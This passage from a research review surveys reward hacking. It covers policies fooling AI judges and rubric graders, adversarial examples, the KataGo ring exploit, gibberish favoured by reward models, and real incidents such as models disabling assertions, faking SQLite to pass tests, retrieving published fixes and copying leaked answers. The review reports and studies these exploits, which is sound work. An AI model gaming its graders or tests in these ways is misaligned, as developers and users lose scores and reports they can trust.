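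The accuracy of the policies' training answers rose early on in 11 of the 12 combinations, which someone watching only the training runs could have mistaken for progress. Policies write these answers with some randomness, and when Wang examined four of the rising combinations, most of the increase came from the policy becoming less random. It gave its preferred answers more often, but those answers had hardly improved.

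Wang found that the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or a slip in arithmetic, with no strange strings of symbols. In one problem, the policy had to find the total number of pictures drawn by three children. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

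### The judge's skill and its lead over the policy

In Wang's comparison of two pairs of judge and policy, a large lead in capability did not keep the judge from being fooled, and the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. A 3-billion-parameter judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its 0.5-billion policy, and a 7-billion judge had 4.9 times as many as its 1.5-billion policy. The 3-billion judge also had the larger lead in measured skill. Its acceptance of wrong answers moved halfway from the starting level to 100% after about 26 steps, while the 7-billion judge took about 90.

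The judge's ability to tell right from wrong was a better guide. Wang measured it before training as the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Judges that did well on this test tended to accept fewer wrong answers in the end. Size alone did not explain the differences, because the Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges all had 7 or 8 billion parameters but varied widely in how often they accepted wrong answers. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of its lead over the policy.

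Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when one model both wrote the solutions and judged them. The model was trained to prefer solutions it had accepted over ones it had rejected. The share of its own GSM8K solutions that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's overrating hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

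The accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. This was deliberate, since the judge can only overrate answers that are wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and r the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × r.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy, so it can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 10 points at 90%. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, 76% to 88% of its answers were correct at the start, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

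This limit on the gap gives less protection than the starting accuracy suggests, because training can lower the accuracy, a. Wang's smaller policy started at 33% accuracy, which limits the gap to 67 points. After training against the weakest judge, its accuracy was 2% and the gap was about 98 points.

Training against one judge can also make a policy better at fooling others. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the wrong answers from Zhou's 4-billion-parameter policy before the policy was trained and 77% afterwards, although the policy never trained against this judge. Judges from other companies also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. Wang's results were more mixed. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, but some that fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge.

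Much larger models show the rise and fall in accuracy that Wang's policies lacked. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, and the policy began slightly below that. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward continued to rise. When the reward came from the answer key instead of the judge, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

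Besides making plausible mistakes, this policy learned to add comments that posed as the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it faster.

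The researchers could see the peak at 72.6% only because they had an answer key. Someone training a model to summarise long documents would see the reward rise but have no obvious point at which to stop.

### Which errors does training find?

Testers have found that some AI judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A judge may have many such flaws, and a training run may exploit only one or none. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaws a run would exploit.

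The study covered 14 known types of absurd answer, including stray punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct and fake system messages. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. Unlike Wang's judges, the judges here were given the correct answer to compare with the policy's.

For each type of answer, Lyu and colleagues measured two things before training: how often the policy wrote it, and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying them gives what they call *exposure*:

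exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this type × share of these that the judge accepts.

The policy wrote 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them are a lone bracket and the judge accepts half of those, it rewards about 5 brackets per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.5). If only 0.3% are lone brackets, it rewards about 0.4 per step at the same acceptance rate.

To detect when a policy had begun to exploit an error, the researchers checked it every ten steps. In each check, the policy answered 100 test problems twice, and the researchers counted the wrong answers of a given type that still satisfied the judge. An *exploitation event* occurs when the share of such answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two checks in a row.

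On its own, the policy wrote only 19 answers out of 174,760 that belonged to any of the 14 absurd types, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with absurd ones, so that each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied each type's share between runs, which showed whether the policy was more likely to exploit a type of answer if it wrote it more often.

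Twelve of the 36 main runs had an exploitation event. In all 12, the policy first exploited the type of answer with the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. The type that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the type that the policy wrote most often was first in only two. No type with an exposure below 1.92 had an event. Before an event, the policy had typically received several hundred rewards for that type of answer.

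In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two types. They chose the types so that exposure predicted one, while the judge's acceptance rate alone, or the policy's habits alone, predicted the other. They recorded their predictions in advance, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

Two checks help show what exploitation needs. In one, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer the policy failed to put in the required box. The policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. In the other, a policy without planted answers trained against a real judge known to be easy to fool. It wrote an answer of one of the 14 types only 5 times in 76,800 and never had an event.

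### From an error that exists to an error that pays

The theorems about reversals don't say whether training will reach one. For the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each possible answer, an average training step changes the number for an answer y in proportion to

P(y) × (reward for y − average reward),

where P(y) is the chance that the policy writes y. An error in the judge therefore has no direct effect on training until the policy happens to write an answer that triggers it. The judge must then score that answer higher than the policy's other answers to the same problem.

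Lyu and colleagues found signs of the last condition too. In one run, they blocked the leading type of absurd answer and predicted that fake system messages would replace it. The judge accepted these messages 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the messages offered little advantage. The policy never started using them.

The same condition may explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group of eight. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. On a problem that the policy can rarely solve, an absurd answer may be the only one the judge accepts. However, Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems came from partly different collections, which could account for some of the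 difference.

Exposure also makes sense of Wang's results. Ordinary wrong solutions made up much of the policies' output from the beginning, and the judges already accepted between a sixth and just over half of these, so the policies didn't need to discover anything unusual. With 64 solutions per step, even the strictest judge would have approved about eight wrong ones in the first step.

A particular error may go unexploited in a particular run, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), goes too far when it calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". At its natural rate, Lyu and colleagues' policy would have written only about eight answers of the 14 types in a run of 300 steps, far too few to learn from. But a rare error is safe only while training is short. At the same rate, the policy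 would collect 400 rewards after roughly 14,000 steps if the judge accepted every such answer.

Exposure before training predicts only which type of error the policy exploits first. In several runs, a second type with low starting exposure later took over because the policy still wrote it occasionally and the judge accepted it more often than the first. Training can also give the policy new errors to exploit, since a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers and rewarding one answer can make related ones more common.

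### When a stronger judge helps

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version already fine-tuned to check mathematics. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it had also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted a lone bracket as correct from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. xVerify, a much smaller judge with 0.5 billion parameters, almost never accepted an absurd answer, and no policy exploited it.

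Outside mathematics there is often no single right answer, so developers give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a policy to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies was the hidden standard. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the policy's newly earned credits for meeting criteria were rejected by all three panel models.

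The rejected share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

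The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or was only roughly on topic.

A better judge also can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges preferred it to the original model if they used the rubric, but preferred the original if they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. The policy had learned to satisfy the rubric, which was itself an approximate model of a good answer.

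### When the gold standard is wrong too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores on general requests. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

Policies trained against non-reasoning judges behaved much like those of Gao and colleagues. Most eventually received the top score from their judge while their gold score fell. With larger judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell.

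The gold score kept rising during training against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers would not have predicted this, since the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored lower (85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement) than the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion (87.8).

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 answers from one of the best-scoring policies. In these answers, the policy refused the user's request and added text endorsing the refusal. The gold-standard judge scored them highly, and it still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it. In a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the policy's answers were preferred to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

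This policy succeeded by the experiment's measures, since both the proxy score and the supposedly true gold score had gone up. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the policies again failed in the usual way, with a falling gold score. The judges may therefore have learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its skills, which would lead a policy to errors that both shared.

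The policies' gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, as one would expect if the policies needed a long time to find the trick. Lyu and colleagues stopped their runs after 300 steps, and most of Wang's ended after 150 to 250, so neither experiment could have revealed an error that takes this long to find.

A refusal won't match an answer key, which is a good reason to trust the mathematics experiments more. But Wang's program for reading final answers was wrong in 5.7% of a sample of 300 apparent cases of fooling, and checking only the final answer doesn't test the reasoning. For open-ended requests, Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that even human labels can differ from what people want, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Experiments that use another model as the gold standard can't measure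 that difference.

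## Tests that search directly for an evaluator's errors

In the training experiments, policies came across an evaluator's errors while learning a task. Researchers can also skip the task and search directly for inputs that a fixed evaluator gets badly wrong. If they find an input that it overrates by 5 points, its worst-case error is at least 5 points, but the error may be large even if they find nothing, because a better search might have succeeded.

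A test like this doesn't predict what ordinary training will find, because the search may turn up inputs that a language model would almost never write by itself.

### Adversarial examples

Much of what researchers know about such searches comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the search may change each number by at most 8/255, which people can hardly see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that classified 94.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but none after a search had altered them.

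One group of explanations starts from how many numbers a picture contains. Suppose a network's score is the sum of a picture's 3,072 numbers, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every number by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 1.7, because the changes mostly cancel. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up and the score moves by about 96. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like such a sum when the changes are small.

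Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric version of this explanation. They adjusted random noise until the network assigned at least 90% probability to a class such as "cat". By one measure, they estimated that real photographs of a class varied in about 10 independent directions, while the generated images that reached this threshold varied in about 3,060 of the possible 3,072. Most of these images look like noise to people.

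A set of images that extends in almost every direction passes close to any picture. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random picture to the set is about 500 if the set extends in few directions and about 50 if it extends in all of them. For comparison, the squared distance between two random pictures is about 512. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer directions were harder to fool, but this correlation doesn't establish that the extra directions cause the weakness.

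Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs contain patterns that help predict the class but that people don't use, and small changes can add or remove them. On this view, the network has correctly learned that these patterns predict the class, and the searcher alters them.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment behind this view:

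1. Take a picture, such as one of a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until a trained network calls it a cat.
3. Label it "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary ones.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 62% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the small changes must have carried information about what real cats look like.

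However, some adversarial examples carry no such information. When the search also had to leave other copies of the network unaffected, a network trained on the results scored only 11%. Crawford and colleagues call these examples *adversarial bugs*, or flaws in one network. To see how common they are, the researchers attacked a network and showed the altered pictures to four copies that had started from different random weights. When each number in a picture could change by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples hardly affected the copies. The share fell to 0.2% when the limit was 8/255, because a search that could make larger changes mostly used patterns that every copy had learned.

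Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are really useful, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. Another proposal is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so changing several unrelated features can also change the one the searcher cares about. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests this could account for all the known facts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes more cautiously that sharing neurons this way is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, and that it adds to the older explanations without replacing them. Crawford and colleagues' results also point to more than one cause.

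### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The network is the evaluator, its estimate is the score, and the true score is the result of the game if both sides play perfectly from the current position. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

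Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could ask KataGo's network about any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead by luring it into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which found a different one. It won:

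- all of 1,000 games against KataGo without look-ahead
- 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is already stronger than the best human players
- 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It is still a poor player. A team member who was new to Go beat it, and it ranked among the novices on a public server. It beats KataGo only by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges.

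The trick has three stages:

1. The adversary places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the empty points next to the ring and captures it.

KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but for most of the game it typically estimates its probability of winning at more than 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

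KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the error may come from how the network counts the empty points next to a group. It may pass totals from stone to neighbouring stone, which works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same points again. Wu estimated that large rings in danger occur in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training would have done little to favour a more complicated method. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, with the ring complete in one and open in the other. The network's internal activity differed sharply in a few places, which gives some support to the idea that the ring is important.

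More look-ahead helps to some extent. The researchers picked ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But they also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and in those positions it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

People can also learn the adversary's strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

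As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the trick before, although many players had practised with KataGo since 2019. KataGo's own training had not revealed it either. After the trick became public, Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, but newly trained adversaries still beat the program.

### Meaningless text that reward models prefer

KataGo's opponents must make legal moves, but a reward model has to score any text, including text that no person would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models from the developer Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

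The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score. They also changed how the language model's output turned into text, so that the search could go beyond ordinary language. They did this in two ways for each reward model. Then they collected 800 responses to 100 requests and compared them with answers from GPT-5. The table gives average scores, and each reward model uses a different scale.

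| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

In each search, between 93% and 100% of the responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. The responses consisted of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages.

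The reward models overrated particular patterns that the search found, not unfamiliar text in general. Random gibberish was at least as unfamiliar but hardly ever beat GPT-5's answers. In one case, the score depended on nearly the whole text. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the last eighth of the responses from the first search, the Llama-based model's average score fell from above 30 to about 7.

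The search needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals. But it was much freer than ordinary training, in which a chatbot normally writes readable text. The researchers also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The experiment is strong evidence that these reward models have very large worst-case errors, but weak evidence that a chatbot trained against them would start writing gibberish.

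Kwa and colleagues had searched automatically for strings that two other reward models would score highly, and found no loophole. The results may differ because of the reward models or the search methods.

### Testing graders of mathematical reasoning at three levels

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for mathematics with increasing amounts of search. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score after the last step is used as the solution's score. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is designed to identify the first wrong step, so the lowest step score is used. All scores run from 0 to 1.

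At the first level, the researchers edited solutions without any search. A good grader's scores shouldn't change when a solution is only reworded, and the two larger models' scores hardly did. But some real errors hardly changed their scores either. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. The paper's discussion describes Skywork as better than Qwen at noticing that a solution belongs to a different question, which contradicts the averages it reports.

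At the second level, a search with access to the models' weights looked for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The researchers ran it on eight solutions and tried the resulting text on solutions to eight new problems:

- The small Skywork model's average score on the new problems rose from 0.31 to 0.92.
- The larger Skywork model's rose from 0.32 to 0.38.
- The Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

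With only eight problems, the last two changes could easily be due to chance. The first is much too large for that.

The third level was ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the policy's score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, its score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply with a single sentence that said it would solve the problem but contained no mathematics, and so no wrong step.

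The direct search failed to fool the Qwen model, but a policy fooled it almost immediately during ordinary training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the wrong steps remained, while the policy could omit them. Even with full access to the model, a test that searches for errors can miss those triggered by inputs outside the range it allows.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the policy's gain against the small Skywork model came from style. On new problems, the original policy's solutions scored 0.246 and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. At the first level, rewording had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The smaller model may be more sensitive to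 style, or the policy may have learned to exploit a weakness that doesn't appear when ordinary solutions are reworded.

The low accuracy is harder to interpret. A policy this small solves very few AIME problems to begin with, and the researchers didn't repeat the training with correct answers as the reward. Accuracy might have stayed low even with a perfect grader, though that grader would not have given such solutions nearly full marks.

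AI judges are also sensitive to superficial changes in their input. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) replaced solutions with short text that contained no reasoning, and the judges approved it more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

### Do evaluators share their errors?

A second evaluator can catch an exploit that works on only one evaluator, but it helps much less against an exploit that works on many. Somebody could also develop that kind of exploit on a freely available model and then use it on one that they can't examine.

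Evaluators do share many of their ordinary errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The usual formula for how many independent judges n such judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 4.6. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or basic design. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision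 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automatic grader tended to be wrong on the same cases.

These figures describe errors on ordinary inputs. An exploit found by search may depend on details of one network, as adversarial bugs do, and the evidence on whether such exploits transfer to other models is mixed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) describes small changes to images, tuned on freely available judges, that also raised scores from larger judges and commercial ones. By contrast, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, mentions optimised text that failed on every model except the one used to find it. Tiwari and colleagues' policies learned quite different habits from the two graders, writing elaborate but faulty solutions for one and an empty promise for the other. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate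 search for each reward model, so their results don't show whether gibberish that fools one would fool the other.

The Go programs provide the clearest case of a shared weakness. Human players, who could adapt their play, used the ring trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, but it chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

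All these programs probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so Wu's explanation could have applied to each of them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a professional-level Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the new program. After further training against it, the adversary won 78%, again by capturing rings. Someone who had tried only the original adversary could have concluded that the new design had nearly solved the problem.

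Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect the training method, because all these programs learned mainly by playing against themselves and may never have faced an opponent that made rings matter. Hossain and colleagues give a similar reason for the shared errors of AI judges, which are often trained and tested in similar ways.

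## Reports from real training runs and evaluations

AI companies and outside testers have also found exploits during their ordinary work, without running experiments to look for them. Most of the models involved are far more capable than those in the experiments, and customers were already using some of them.

### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns these responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. Composer exploited two faults in the reward rules.

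The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores −1 and the model succeeds 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

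The second fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Edits became rarer until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploits easier to catch, because code that passes a benchmark may not satisfy people who need it to work. But Cursor discovered the drop in edits through monitoring. The training as a whole seems to have helped. In a test on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

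*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to favour a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbots mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. A reward model that favoured a less conspicuous word than "goblin" could go undetected for a long time.

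### Programs that pass their tests without working

A capable model can often work out which inputs the automatic tests will use. Rogero quotes the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that noticed, during training, that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. The model therefore planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

*SysAdmin* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which GPT-5 Mini had to build the database program SQLite but couldn't compile it. The model read the test file and wrote a fake SQLite that gave the right replies to the test's queries, along with dummy files to satisfy the other checks. Models can also exploit speed tests. According to *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, models asked to make software faster have removed features or fitted the code to the test inputs.

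The US standards agency NIST has published counts of what Hamin and Edelman, of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call *grader gaming*: solutions that score well without doing what the task was meant to require. They describe a search for such cases in the agency's old evaluation records.

In SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, models have to fix real bugs in public software. In one task, a program stopped because an assertion (a line that halts the program when something is wrong) failed. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion and left the bug in place. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests in ways like this. The reviewers found no such cases among four other models. The rate is 1% for o4-mini and 0.2% across all five models.

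Grader gaming was more common on a security benchmark, where models succeeded by gaming the grader in at least 4.8% of the records. Models had to use a particular flaw to produce an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the rate depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark contains.

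Failed attempts were much more common than successes. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models sometimes rewrote the tests, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring program restores the original tests before running them.

### Looking up the answer

A benchmark score is also an approximate model, because people use it to predict how well an AI system will solve new problems. A system can exploit the score by submitting a fix that was already published. The fix works, but the score no longer shows whether the system could have worked it out itself.

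In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another collection of real bugs. The model solved 87.1% of the tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, it had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web, so retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its score.

When Cursor then removed each project's history and blocked most internet access, the score fell by 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of those bugs unaided, but it looked up the fix when it could. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell more, from 74.7% to 54.0%. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a similar drop of 21.48 points for one leading model on a corrected version of the benchmark.

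Looking up fixes can also exaggerate progress. On a related benchmark with several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under the usual conditions and the older Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. Under the stricter conditions they scored 82.0% and 76.1%, which reduced the newer model's lead from about 15 points to 6. Some of Opus 4.8's lost points may come from losing access to ordinary documentation.

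### A self-improving agent and its judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes in unusual detail what went wrong with a set of AI agents that Wahi ran for several months. The agents reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. An AI judge scored much of their work, and other language models rewrote the agents' instructions to raise the score. This was a search over instructions, and no model's weights changed.

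In early runs, the agents could read the expected answers in files left over from previous evaluations. One agent copied them and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agent's file access, it scored 32, or 68.1%. Agents had also scored 100% on five other sets, where their scores without the leaked answers ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

A mistake in one of the contract cases revealed the copying. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi later added impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score would set off an alarm.

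Removing the files didn't stop the optimiser from exploiting the judge. In the compliance tasks, the judge compared an agent's explanation with a human reviewer's and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

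Another exploit depended on the program that read the judge's replies. In an early system for rating code from 1 to 5, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote replies without scores, and the program filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

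Wrong labels also caused problems. A faulty program had marked some contract clauses as acceptable although human reviewers had written that they weren't. An agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. After tuning on 15 code folders, the judge gave exactly the same rating as human experts 80% of the time, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. People had rated only 15 of the folders, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the rest, so part of the drop may come from that model's errors.

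Four rewrites of the rubric brought no improvement. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi considers the most effective change. But the original version had already reached 46.3%, so the overall gain was agreement on three more folders out of 54, measured in single runs.

In the later design, fixed rules could overrule an AI reviewer that approved changes to the instructions. Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes in about 50 rounds. Six of these had the reviewer's approval but then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the empty rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human check caught it.

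On the largest set, optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 cases that the optimiser never saw. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but the 10.5-point gain amounts to only two cases. An AI judge also scored both groups, so a trick of phrasing could have raised both scores. All the models came from a single family.

### The same tasks for several models

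*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared leading models, mostly from 2025, on eight tasks. In each, a model could score well by doing something that developers or users wouldn't want. In one task, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The grading program checked only whether every answer was present and in the right format, so the model could pass by inventing a summary. In another, one of the tests for a program expected a wrong answer, so the model could pass every test only by writing code that gave that answer.

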